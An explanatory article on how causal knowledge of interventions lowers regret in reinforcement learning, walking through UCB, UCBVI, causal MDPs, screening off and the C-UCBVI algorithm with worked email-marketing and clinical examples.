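# How causal knowledge of interventions reduces regret in reinforcement learning

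## Reinforcement learning, interventions and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes the current situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how good the immediate result was. The agent starts without information about which actions are good, so it has to try them. Whenever it tries a bad one, it collects less reward than a better-informed agent would have. Regret is the total of that lost reward.

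The more actions an agent can choose from, the more regret it can expect. The number of actions gets very large when each decision sets several things at once. *Causal Markov Decision Processes* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) gives the examples of a marketer who chooses the product, content, purpose and sending time of an email, and a doctor who adjusts drug doses, exercise and sleep together. If all these choices affect the outcome through a few intermediate quantities, such as the customer's interest in the product, an agent that knows this may not need to try every combination.

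### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state s describes the current situation, such as how loyal a customer is. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward R(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the process moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

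In an episodic MDP, the agent acts in episodes of H steps, and every episode begins from a fresh starting state. There are S states and A actions, and after K episodes the agent has taken T = KH steps. The agent does not know the transition probabilities. Most of the theory below assumes that it knows the rewards, which simplifies the proofs without changing much.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state and every step of the episode. The choice of action depends on the step because an action that only brings reward later is useless at the end of an episode. The value function $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the agent is in state s and follows π. Q(s,a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. $V_h^*(s)$ is the value under the best policy.

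A toy version of the email problem has two steps per episode. The customer is either cold or warm and always starts cold. A sales offer earns an expected 0.2 from a cold customer and 0.8 from a warm one, and leaves a cold customer cold. A newsletter earns nothing, but it turns a cold customer warm half the time. At the last step the offer is best, so the last-step values are 0.2 (cold) and 0.8 (warm). At the first step, an offer gives 0.2 now and 0.2 later, for a total of 0.4. A newsletter gives nothing now and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 later. So the best policy sends the newsletter first, and its value is 0.5. This backward calculation, from the last step to the first, is called value iteration.

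### Regret

Regret adds up, over all episodes, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy that the agent actually used:

$$\text{Regret} = \text{gap}_1 + \text{gap}_2 + \dots + \text{gap}_K, \qquad \text{gap}_k = V_1^*(s^{(k)}) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s^{(k)})$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the starting state of episode k and $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy in that episode. Suppose the agent in the email example goes through three episodes like this:

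| Episode | Policy | Value | Regret in the episode | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newsletter, then newsletter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Offer, then offer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Newsletter, then offer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The total is 0.6. The formula uses expected values, so luck in an episode doesn't change the regret for that episode. If the newsletter in episode 3 doesn't interest the customer, the agent collects only 0.2, but its regret for that episode is still zero because it followed the best policy.

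No reward exceeds 1, so regret is at most T. An agent that learns nothing can keep losing a fixed amount per step, in which case its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret instead grows like √T, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 per step after ten thousand steps and 0.001 after a million. Most results in this area have the √T form and differ in the factor multiplying √T.

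### Optimism

An agent that always takes the action with the best average reward so far may settle on a mediocre one because a better one gave low rewards at first, while an agent that experiments forever keeps losing reward on worse actions. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, call this the exploration versus exploitation dilemma. A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state, where the agent repeatedly picks one of A actions ("arms").

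Their answer, the UCB algorithm, is to be optimistic. For each action the agent computes the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data, and then it takes the action for which this upper confidence bound is highest. In the form that *Improved Regret Bounds for the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* gives, the bound at trial t for an action with n trials behind it is

average reward + √(2 log t / n).

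If, after 100 trials, one action has an average of 0.6 from 80 trials and another an average of 0.4 from 20, their upper bounds are about 0.94 and 1.08. The agent therefore tries the second action, despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.4, the action's bound drops below the other's after about a dozen more trials, and the agent switches back. Optimism therefore leads the agent either to gain from an action that is good or to collect data that lower the action's bound.

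### UCBVI, a structure-blind learner

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, carried this idea over to episodic MDPs with an algorithm named UCBVI, for upper confidence bound value iteration. Before each episode it does the following:

1. For every state and action, it counts the past visits n(s,a) and how often each next state followed. The observed frequencies serve as estimated transition probabilities, P̂(s'|s,a).
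2. It runs value iteration on the estimated model, from the last step back to the first, and adds a bonus to every action's value: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ P̂(s'|s,a) V(s') + bonus(s,a). It caps the result at H and never lets it rise above the previous episode's estimate. A pair that the agent has never tried gets the maximum, H.
3. It plays the episode by taking the action with the highest Q at every step.

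The simple version of the bonus is 7HL/√n(s,a), where L is a logarithmic term. It includes the factor H because the remaining reward could be anything between 0 and H. Azar and his co-authors proved that, with this bonus, regret is at most Õ(H√(SAT)) with high probability once T is large. The notation Õ(·) marks an upper bound on growth that leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The shape of this bound is not hard to recover. With high probability the optimistic value is at least the true best value, so the regret of an episode is at most the gap between what the agent's optimistic calculation promised and what its policy is really worth. That gap is roughly the sum of the bonuses along the way. Each bonus is about H/√n, and the sum of 1/√n over n visits is about 2√n. The worst case spreads T visits evenly over all SA state-action pairs, which gives SA × 2√(T/(SA)) = 2√(SAT). Multiply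 by H and the bound appears. (The real proof also has to handle errors in the estimated values of later states, which is where the requirement of a large T comes from.)

The refined bonus replaces the range H with the observed variance of the next state's value. The next-state variances along an episode add up to no more than the variance of the episode's total reward, so they cannot all be at their maximum. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H, to Õ(√(HSAT)) for T ≥ H³S³A and SA ≥ H.

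Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, re-examined the proofs and found that smaller bonuses suffice, with 2HL/√n(s,a) in the simple case. They also corrected the condition for the simple bound, which needs T ≥ H²S³A, not the T ≥ HS³A stated in the original theorem. Such constants matter in practice. On RiverSwim, a small test problem in which the agent must swim against a current, their version of the refined algorithm had about half the regret of the original version.

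UCBVI estimates transitions separately for each state-action pair, without using any structure the pairs share. Even a thousand visits to one pair do not change the estimates for another pair whose action differs only in a trivial detail.

### Why the number of actions matters

No algorithm can avoid the √A without further assumptions. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) sets out the bandit case, where the reason is easiest to see. Over T steps, at least one of the A actions gets no more than T/A trials. An average of n noisy observations is accurate only to about 1/√n, so the agent cannot reliably detect an advantage of √(A/T) for that action. If one action has this advantage and the agent cannot find it, it loses √(A/T) on most steps, for a total regret of about T × √(A/T) = √(AT).

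With 100 actions and 10,000 steps, some action gets at most 100 trials, so an advantage of 0.1 can go undetected, and the loss is then on the order of 1,000. The theorem includes a factor of 1/24, so the worst-case loss it guarantees is closer to 42. This factor doesn't change how the loss grows with the number of actions, A.

For episodic MDPs the corresponding lower bound is Ω(√(HSAT)), where Ω(·) marks a lower bound on growth. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves this rigorously, though its formula looks different because its T counts episodes. The proof uses MDPs that amount to large bandits. The agent walks down a tree of states to one of many leaves, takes an action there, and lands in either a good state that pays reward or a bad one that pays nothing. Every choice leads to the good state half the time, except one action at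 one leaf, which has slightly better odds. Nothing elsewhere in the tree helps the agent find that action, so it must try the combinations of leaf and action one by one.

The refined UCBVI bound matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only after a long initial period. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this initial period by modifying MVP, another optimistic algorithm. They allow transition probabilities to change from step to step, which raises the best possible rate to H√(SAT), and their algorithm achieves this rate for any number of episodes. The √A factor must remain because the lower bound covers every algorithm. MVP also has large constants, and in the RiverSwim test by Drago and colleagues, its regret had not begun to level off by the time both versions of UCBVI were clearly learning. UCBVI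 therefore remains a sensible baseline.

### Causal graphs and interventions

The lower bound relies on actions that carry no information about one another. Causal knowledge is one way to connect them. The standard way to write it down is a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow into it.

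An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x. It deletes every arrow into X from the graph, because the usual causes of X no longer affect its value. The rest of the graph stays the same.

Setting a variable differs from observing its value, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give the example of a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1. Patients' ages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and are evenly distributed. Physicians give treatment 0 only to patients aged 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0, only patients younger than 0.4 recover. Under treatment 1, the cutoff is somewhat lower, and is assumed here to be 0.3.

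| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: among patients who got it from the physicians | 0 | 0.375 |
| Doing: if the clinic gives it to everyone | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Treatment 0 is the better treatment, but it looks useless in the clinic's records because the physicians give it only to patients who are too old to recover under either treatment. Age influences both treatment and recovery, and the intervention do(X = 0) removes the arrow from age to treatment. The chance of recovery is zero given X = 0, but 0.4 given do(X = 0).

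An agent that chooses its own actions is on the "doing" side of this table. It sets the treatment regardless of what the physicians would have done, so the outcomes it records reflect the effect of the treatment. An action in reinforcement learning can therefore be read as an intervention, and an action that sets several variables at once is an intervention on all of them.

### How many interventions there are

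Suppose the agent can set N variables, each of which has ℓ possible values, and every intervention sets all of them. The number of interventions is then

A = ℓ^N.

An email with four features and five options for each gives 5⁴ = 625 possible emails. With eight such features there are 390,625. Even with only two values per variable, the numbers soon get out of hand:

| Variables N (two values each) | Interventions A | √A |
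|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 32,768 |

Each extra variable multiplies A by ℓ and the regret bound by √ℓ. The square root slows this growth, but the bound still grows exponentially in N.

The quantity √(HSAT) is smaller than T, the largest possible loss, only when T exceeds HSA. With 10 states, 10 steps per episode and 20 two-valued variables, HSA is about 105 million steps, or more than ten million episodes. Until then, the bound is no better than the largest possible loss, even with the constants and logarithms left out. UCBVI provably reaches its best rate when T ≥ H³S³A, which here is about a trillion steps, far more than a marketer could collect from customers or a doctor from patients.

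The lower bound, however, holds for the worst MDP of a given size, so a learner that can rule out the worst ones in advance may do better. Lu and colleagues rule them out with the causal MDP, in which interventions affect the reward and the next state only through a few observed parent variables. Their algorithm, C-UCBVI, learns about the values of those parents instead of about each of the ℓ^N interventions.

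## The causal Markov decision process and its assumptions

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Prior Causal Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2022; the published version of their 2021 paper) defines a causal MDP as an MDP whose actions are interventions and whose variables form three layers. The agent can set the variables in the bottom layer. It can observe but not set the parent variables, which form the middle layer. The top layer contains the two outcomes, which are the reward and the next state. The bottom layer influences the top layer only through the middle one.

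In the email example, the features that the marketer sets influence the parents, which include the customer's interest in the product, how good the price looks, and whether the customer has put anything in the shopping cart. The parents affect the reward (whether the customer buys something) and the next state (how loyal and willing to shop the customer is).

After the agent chooses an intervention a in state s, the parents take a set of values z, such as "interested, good price, empty cart". The reward and the next state s' then follow from s and z. The agent sees s before it acts but sees z only afterwards, so it can't use z to choose that action.

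The reward and the next state have separate causal graphs and may have different parents. Lu and her co-authors pool the two sets of parents, so z includes them all. The graphs contain the same variables in every state, but the probabilities can differ. For example, the same discount may be more likely to interest a new customer than a loyal one.

The causal bandit is the version of this problem with one state and one step. In each round, the agent chooses an intervention, then sees the parent values and a reward. Lu, Meisami and colleagues (2019) analysed this version first, in *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge*, and the causal MDP adds states that the agent's actions can change.

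### A running example

In the first experiment in the 2022 paper, the agent can set three variables with four values each. Every intervention sets all three, so there are A = 4³ = 64 interventions. Three binary parents give Z = 2³ = 8 possible assignments of parent values. Three binary state components give S = 2³ = 8 states, and each episode has H = 5 steps.

The variables in the experiment have no names. In marketing terms, the three features could be product, purpose and sending time. The parents could be whether the customer is interested, whether the price looks good and whether the cart has anything in it. The state could record whether the customer is loyal, is willing to shop and has bought recently.

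(The general definition also allows interventions on only some of the variables. Each feature then has a fifth option, "leave it alone", and A rises to 5³ = 125.)

A learner that ignores causal structure, such as UCBVI, has to estimate the probabilities of eight next states for each of 8 × 64 = 512 state-action pairs. Only seven of the eight probabilities are free because they sum to one, so there are 512 × 7 = 3,584 unknown numbers. If the next state depends only on the state s and the parent assignment z, there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs (s, z) and 64 × 7 = 448 unknown numbers.

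### The two identities

The step from 512 pairs to 64 rests on two equations:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_z P(s'|s,z)\,P(z|s,a)$$

$$R(s,a) = \sum_z R(s,z)\,P(z|s,a)$$

R(s,z) is the expected reward in state s when the parents have the values z. The marginals P(z|s,a) are the probabilities that the parents have the values z after intervention a in state s.

The first equation takes two steps to derive. For any variables at all, the rules of probability allow splitting the chance of s' by the value of z:

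$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_z P(s'|s,a,z)\,P(z|s,a)$$

So far this saves nothing, because the first factor still contains a. The second step uses screening off, the assumption that the reward and the next state are each independent of the intervention given the state and the parent values. For the next state, this means P(s'|s,a,z) = P(s'|s,z), which removes a from the first factor. The same two steps give the equation for the reward.

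Suppose there is one state and one parent, the customer's interest. An interested customer buys with probability 0.9 and is loyal at the next step with probability 0.6. For an uninterested customer, both probabilities are 0.1.

| Email | Chance of interest | Chance of purchase | Chance of loyalty at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 |
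| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Third, never sent | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 |

The agent can predict the results of the third email without sending it, because it knows how often that email interests customers and has learned from the other two emails what interested and uninterested customers do.

### Where screening off comes from

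In a causal graph, screening off follows from the Markov condition, under which a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not one of its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* shows that the joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable, P(variable | its parents). An intervention on the email features replaces only the factors for those features, so the factor for the reward, P(reward | s, z), is the same under all 64 interventions.

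This argument requires the graph to include every common cause of its variables. Suppose payday makes customers both more interested and more likely to buy, but the agent doesn't observe it. If a customer shows interest after a dull email, payday is a likely explanation. The dullness of the email is then evidence that the customer has money to spend, even when the agent already knows the customer is interested, so interest doesn't screen off the email from the purchase. Screening off would hold again if the state included whether it was payday.

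*Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, 2022) states the requirement for bandits without using a graph. Given z, the reward must have the same distribution under every action. The paper shows that this condition is strictly weaker than observing all the parents of the reward. Lu and colleagues had already noted in their bandit paper that the observed variables need not be the direct parents. If the agent can't observe a customer's interest but can observe other variables that lie on every path from the email to the purchase, those variables can replace the parents. Z is then the number of values that these variables can take together.

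### What the agent knows and what it sees

| | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Told in advance | The 64 interventions; which three variables are the parents; the marginals P(z\|s,a); the rewards R(s,z) |
| Sees after each action | The parent values z, the reward and the next state |
| Has to learn | P(s'\|s,z) for 64 pairs of a state and a parent assignment |
| Need not know | The other arrows in the graph |

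The other arrows run among the email features and from the features to the parents. Sending time might affect interest directly, or only through whether the customer reads the email. The agent does not need this distinction, because P(z|s,a) already combines the effects of every path from the email to the parents.

The marginals give the learner a lot of information, though. They consist of 512 distributions over eight assignments, or 3,584 free numbers, exactly as many as a structure-blind learner has to estimate. Someone has to supply these numbers before learning starts, and the other arrows can make that much easier. In the simulations in the 2019 bandit paper, each parent depends on only one of the variables that the agent can set. If the same were true here, and the parents varied independently of each other, 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 numbers would be enough, one probability for each combination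 of parent, feature value and state.

### The five premises

C-UCBVI has lower regret than a structure-blind learner only if the following premises hold, at least approximately:

1. The agent knows which variables are the parents.
2. The agent observes the parents' values after each action.
3. The parents screen off the action.
4. The agent knows the marginals.
5. Z is small compared with A.

The assumptions all hold in the running example because the experimenters built the simulation that way. Another email problem, in the 2019 bandit paper, is closer to practice. Lu and colleagues modelled it on campaign data from Adobe. The reward is whether the recipient clicks on a link in the email. The marketer chooses among three products, four purposes and three sending times. The company has a pool of emails for each combination of product and purpose, and draws one at random. The parents are the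 length of the subject line (under seven words or not), the template (one of two) and the sending time. The marketer can't set the subject length or the template, since both depend on which email is drawn.

The causal MDP excludes parents that the agent can set, such as sending time, which the marketer controls. Lu and colleagues argue that an agent able to set the parents could set only those, which would leave an ordinary MDP. This works only if the agent can set all of them.

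**Known parents.** The parents are easiest to know when people designed the mechanism. If an online shop's software calculates a product's search rank from three scores, the parents of that rank are in the code. Customers' behaviour has no such code. Lu and her co-authors mention that, historically, recipients were more likely to open emails with short subject lines. But this evidence is observational, and the pattern could also arise if popular products tended to get short subject lines. Methods for discovering causal graphs from data exist, but Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, point out that these methods remain imperfect and typically require full knowledge of the relevant distributions. They conclude that in practice the graph is more likely to be unknown, in which case the agent has to learn the parents or do without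 them.

**Observed values.** Adobe can read the subject line and template off the email it has just sent, but in the causal MDP's email example, one of the parents is the customer's interest, which the company can't observe directly. It sees only signs of interest, such as clicks and page visits, and two customers with the same clicks may differ in how interested they are. In the same paper's health-care example, some parents are easy to measure and others are not. A finger clip measures blood oxygen in seconds, but measuring micronutrient levels usually takes a blood test, and few patients would accept one at every step.

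**Screening off.** A recipient reacts to the email, not to the settings that produced it, so variables that described the email completely, along with its arrival time, would screen off the marketer's choices from the recipient's reaction. Subject length, template and sending time describe very little of the email. In the simulated Adobe problem, the click probability depends only on these three variables and ranges from 2/9 to 2/3. If the three variables are the same, a recipient with no use for Photoshop is therefore as likely to click on a Photoshop email as on one for any other product, which is hard to believe of real recipients.

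Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a treatment by a measurement, such as heart rhythm, instead of by the outcome that matters, such as survival. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* proposes what is in effect a screening-off test, which requires that the rate of the true outcome not depend on the treatment, given the history of the measurement. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs against irregular heartbeat because people with the condition have a higher risk of sudden cardiac death. A large trial named CAST found that sudden cardiac deaths were twice as common among patients on such a drug as among those on a placebo, according to *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* An agent that took heart rhythm as the only parent of survival would have kept recommending the drugs, which evidently affected survival by some other route. Bilodeau and colleagues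 warn that helpful structure of this kind often cannot be verified.

**Known marginals.** The Adobe problem is a favourable case here too. If 30 of the 100 emails in a pool have a short subject line and the first template, the company can count them and know that a random draw produces that combination with probability 0.3. But it would have to estimate the probability that a new kind of email will interest a customer who has stopped buying, perhaps using data from earlier campaigns. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, prove that an agent with no information about the marginals cannot improve on the worst-case regret of a structure-blind learner.

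**Few parent values.** The running example has 8 parent assignments for 64 interventions. The Adobe problem has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 for 80 interventions, counting those that leave some features alone. But Z grows exponentially in the number of parents, just as A grows exponentially in the number of variables the agent can set. A doctor who tracked ten blood values, each low, normal or high, would have Z = 3¹⁰ = 59,049, probably more than the number of treatments under consideration.

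This premise can also conflict with screening off. The obvious remedy for a doubtful set of parents is to add variables, so that fewer of the action's effects can bypass them, but each added binary variable doubles Z. In the running example, three more would bring Z to 64, the same as A, so there would no longer be fewer pairs to learn about.

### Known rewards

Lu and her co-authors also assume that the agent knows the expected reward R(s,z) for every state and parent assignment. With these rewards and the marginals, the agent can compute the immediate reward of all 64 emails in every state before it sends any. In the 2022 paper, they justify the assumption as a simplification, because estimating rewards is not the main difficulty in reinforcement learning. In the 2021 version, they follow Azar and colleagues in saying that extending the algorithm to unknown, random rewards "poses no real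 difficulty".

An extra bonus for unknown rewards would hardly change the total bonus, and would not change how the regret bound grows. A reward is a single number between 0 and 1, so its average over n visits is off by about 1/√n. The bonus C-UCBVI already adds for the unknown transitions is larger by a factor of about H√S, which is 14 in the running example.

In a causal bandit, the same assumption would leave the agent nothing to learn. A bandit has only one state and therefore no transitions to learn, so an agent that knew the rewards and the marginals could calculate the best intervention immediately and would have no regret. The 2019 bandit paper therefore treats the rewards as unknown. In the causal MDP, the agent still has to learn how the next state depends on the current state and the parent values.

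## How C-UCBVI learns from parent values

C-UCBVI is based on C-UCB, an algorithm for causal bandits from the 2019 paper by Lu and colleagues. A bandit has only one state, so C-UCB doesn't have to plan ahead, and its use of the parent values is easier to see.

### C-UCB, the bandit version

The ordinary UCB algorithm keeps an average reward for every action and adds a margin for uncertainty. C-UCB keeps an average for every assignment of parent values instead. If the agent has seen the assignment z in n(z) earlier rounds, the upper confidence bound for z is

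$$U(z) = \text{average reward in those rounds} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n(z)}}$$

Here δ is a small probability of error, which Lu and colleagues set to 1/T². The agent then scores every intervention by averaging these bounds with the marginals:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_z P(z|a)\,U(z)$$

C-UCBVI takes the intervention with the highest score, observes the parent values and the reward, and updates the average reward for those parent values.

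In the simulated Adobe problem, the agent keeps 12 averages for 80 interventions. Suppose a recipient clicks on a morning email with a short subject line and the first template. The agent updates the average for that combination. This changes the score of every intervention that can produce the combination, whatever the product. The average therefore mixes clicks on emails for different products, which is sound only if the click is independent of the product given the parents' values.

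Lu and colleagues prove that the regret of C-UCB is Õ(√(ZT)), whereas the bound for UCB is Õ(√(AT)). Bilodeau and colleagues give both bounds with explicit constants, for rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows their values for the Adobe problem, with Z = 12, A = 80 and a million emails, assuming the agent knows the marginals exactly.

| Algorithm | Regret is at most | Adobe problem, T = 1,000,000 |
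|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2A + 4√(2AT log T) | about 188,000 |
| C-UCB | 2Z + 6√(ZT log T) + (log T)√(2T) | about 97,000 |

The ratio is 1.9, somewhat less than √(80/12) ≈ 2.6, because C-UCB has slightly worse constants and an extra term.

Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and the difference in practice can be larger. In one simulation with 256 interventions and 16 parent assignments, Lu and colleagues found that after a few hundred rounds their causal algorithms had about a third of the regret of the standard ones. They also tested C-TS, which draws a random plausible reward for each z instead of an optimistic one. Its regret has a bound of the same order, on average over a prior distribution of problems. Bilodeau and colleagues simulated a bandit with two parent assignments, in which one intervention almost always produced the better assignment and all the others almost always produced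 the worse one. Adding more of the worse interventions increased UCB's regret but didn't change C-UCB's.

Causal knowledge alone doesn't guarantee this result. Nair, Patil and Sinha (2020), in *Budgeted and Non-budgeted Causal Bandits*, proposed C-UCB-2, which also uses the causal graph but keeps one confidence bound per intervention instead of one per parent assignment. They prove that, for any fixed problem, its regret stays below a constant however long it runs. But the constant depends on the problem, and in the simulation by Bilodeau and colleagues, the regret of C-UCB-2 grew with the number of interventions and was higher than that of plain UCB.

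### When interventions have similar effects

The √Z in the bound can overstate how hard a problem is. If two emails interest almost the same share of customers, they earn almost the same reward, so choosing the wrong one adds little regret.

Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*. In their setting, each option has a known probability distribution over outcomes. The learner picks an option, then sees which outcome occurred and its loss. A causal bandit with known marginals has the same form, with interventions as the options and parent assignments as the outcomes. They prove a regret bound of order √(CT log A), plus a term that doesn't grow with T. C, which they call the capacity, measures how much the distributions differ. It is at most the smaller of Z − 1 and A − 1, and it shrinks to zero as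 the distributions become identical.

With two interventions, whose marginals are P and Q, the capacity is of the same order as

$$\sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{P(z)+Q(z)}$$

This sum is about 0.5 for two emails that interest customers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, and about 0.001 if the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.70. The square root of the ratio of the two sums is 23, so the regret bound is roughly twenty times smaller for the similar pair, although Z = 2 in both cases.

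The same paper considers a learner that knows all the distributions but sees only the expected loss of the option it picked, not an outcome. Eldowa and colleagues construct sets of options for which this learner's regret must be at least of order √(AT), even as the options become almost identical. Knowing the marginals is therefore not enough for an agent in a causal bandit, which also has to see which parent values occurred.

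### The steps of C-UCBVI

In a causal MDP the agent already knows the rewards, but it has to learn how each step changes the state. Lu and colleagues combine the averaging step of C-UCB with the backward calculation of UCBVI. The link between the two is a value for each pair of a state and a parent assignment. They write q_h(s,z) for the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the state is s and the parents turn out to have the values z. The agent can't choose z, so it can't act on q directly. It can only choose interventions that make a good z more likely:

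$$Q_h(s,a) = \sum_z P(z|s,a)\,q_h(s,z)$$

Before the first episode the agent knows nothing about the transitions, and it sets every Q to H, the highest total reward possible. After each episode it does the following:

1. **Count.** N(s,z) is the number of past steps in which the state was s and the parents had the values z. N(s,z,s') is the number of those steps that led to the next state s'.
2. **Estimate the transitions.** P̂(s'|s,z) = N(s,z,s') / N(s,z).
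3. **Compute the bonus.** b(s,z) = 7HL√(S/N(s,z)), where L = log(5SHKZT/δ) is a logarithmic term and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
4. **Compute q.** Working from the last step back to the first, q_h(s,z) = R(s,z) + Σ P̂(s'|s,z) V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,z), with a cap at H. The value after the last step is zero. A pair that the agent has never seen gets q = H.
5. **Score the interventions.** At each step of the backward calculation, Q_h(s,a) is the average of q_h(s,z) over the marginals, and V_h(s) is the highest Q_h(s,a) over all interventions.

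In the next episode, the agent takes the intervention with the highest Q at every step.

Interventions appear only in the last item of the list. In the running example, the agent does all its counting and estimating for 64 pairs (s,z), then uses the results to calculate the scores of the 512 pairs (s,a). It records which intervention it took, but the calculation doesn't use that record.

The counts combine visits from different steps of the episode, as in UCBVI, because the transition probabilities are the same at every step. They also combine visits that followed different interventions, which is sound only under screening off. To compute these counts, the agent must know which variables are the parents and see their values.

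### The size of the bonus

The bonus in UCBVI is 7HL/√n(s,a), with no factor √S. Azar and colleagues leave this factor out because the agent only needs the expected value of the next state, a single number that is easier to estimate than the S probabilities in the next-state distribution for a state-action pair. They bound the error in that number for the true best value function, and deal separately with the difference between the true and estimated values.

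C-UCBVI uses a larger bonus than UCBVI because it covers the error in all S probabilities together. UCRL2, an older algorithm that doesn't use causal structure, also works with the whole distribution. The regret bounds for both algorithms contain a factor of S where the bound for UCBVI contains √S. The causal structure doesn't seem to require this extra √S. Azar and colleagues' argument for pairs (s,a) should also work for pairs (s,z), so a better bonus would probably remove it.

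The constants in the bonus are very large. In the running example, with 5,000 episodes of five steps and a 5% chance of failure, L is about 29 and the bonus is about 2,870/√N. The bonus stays above H = 5, the cap on q, until a pair has about 330,000 visits, but the whole experiment has only 25,000 steps. Every q would therefore stay at 5, all interventions would remain tied, and the agent would learn nothing. C-UCBVI clearly did better than UCBVI in the experiment, so the simulation must have used a smaller bonus.

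The proof would also hold with a much smaller bonus. It requires the bonus to cover the estimation error, which in the running example is at most about 20H/√N. A bonus of that size would be more than 25 times smaller than the stated one and would fall below the cap after a few hundred visits.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the only parent is whether an email strikes the subscriber as pushy. Every episode has five steps and begins with a new subscriber. After the first email, the subscriber is either warm or cold. From earlier data, the agent estimates that a warm subscriber is worth 1.5 over the rest of the episode and a cold one 0.5.

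The agent has records of 1,000 first emails, all copies of Email 1. Of these, 900 did not seem pushy and 100 did. We set the bonus to 45/√N to keep the numbers manageable.

- **Not pushy.** The immediate reward is 0.2. Of the 900 subscribers, 720 became warm and 180 became cold, so the expected value of the next state is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The bonus is 45/√900 = 1.5. This gives q = 0.2 + 1.3 + 1.5 = 3.
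- **Pushy.** The immediate reward is 0, and all 100 subscribers became cold, which is worth 0.5. The bonus is 45/√100 = 4.5. This gives q = 0 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.

The pushy emails did worse in the data, but the agent has seen fewer of them, so they get a larger bonus, which more than makes up for the difference.

Email 1 seems pushy to 10% of subscribers and Email 2 to 80%. Their scores are

Q(Email 1) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2

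Q(Email 2) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6

The agent chooses Email 2, which it has never sent, because Email 2 is the better way to find out what pushy emails do.

Over the following episodes, new data show that pushy emails still don't interest subscribers. The bonus shrinks, and q for pushy emails falls from 5 to 2. The other q would change too, but it stays at 3 here for simplicity. The table adds a third email that the agent never sends and that half of the subscribers would find pushy.

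| | Chance of seeming pushy | Q before | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Email 2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 |
| Email 3, never sent | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 |

The agent now prefers Email 1. (It would have switched as soon as the q for pushy emails fell below 3, since at that point all three emails have the same score.)

The score of Email 3 dropped from 4.0 to 2.5 before the agent ever tried it, so the agent has no reason to send it. UCBVI would still give Email 3 the maximum score of 5 and would have to try it. It would have to do the same for every other email it hadn't sent, even if there were thousands and they all worked by being pushy.

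The marginals also limit the agent's incentive to explore a rare parent value. Suppose a parent assignment has never occurred and has a probability of 0.01 under a certain email. Its q is 5, but it adds only 0.05 to that email's score. If no intervention can produce the assignment, its marginals are zero and its q has no effect.

### The cost in computation

C-UCBVI needs less data than UCBVI when Z is small, but it still has to score every intervention. After each episode, step 5 takes H × S × A × Z multiplications. The running example needs only 5 × 8 × 64 × 8 = 20,480. With 30 two-valued features, there are about a billion interventions, so step 5 takes about 340 billion multiplications and the agent needs a table of marginals with about 69 billion entries.

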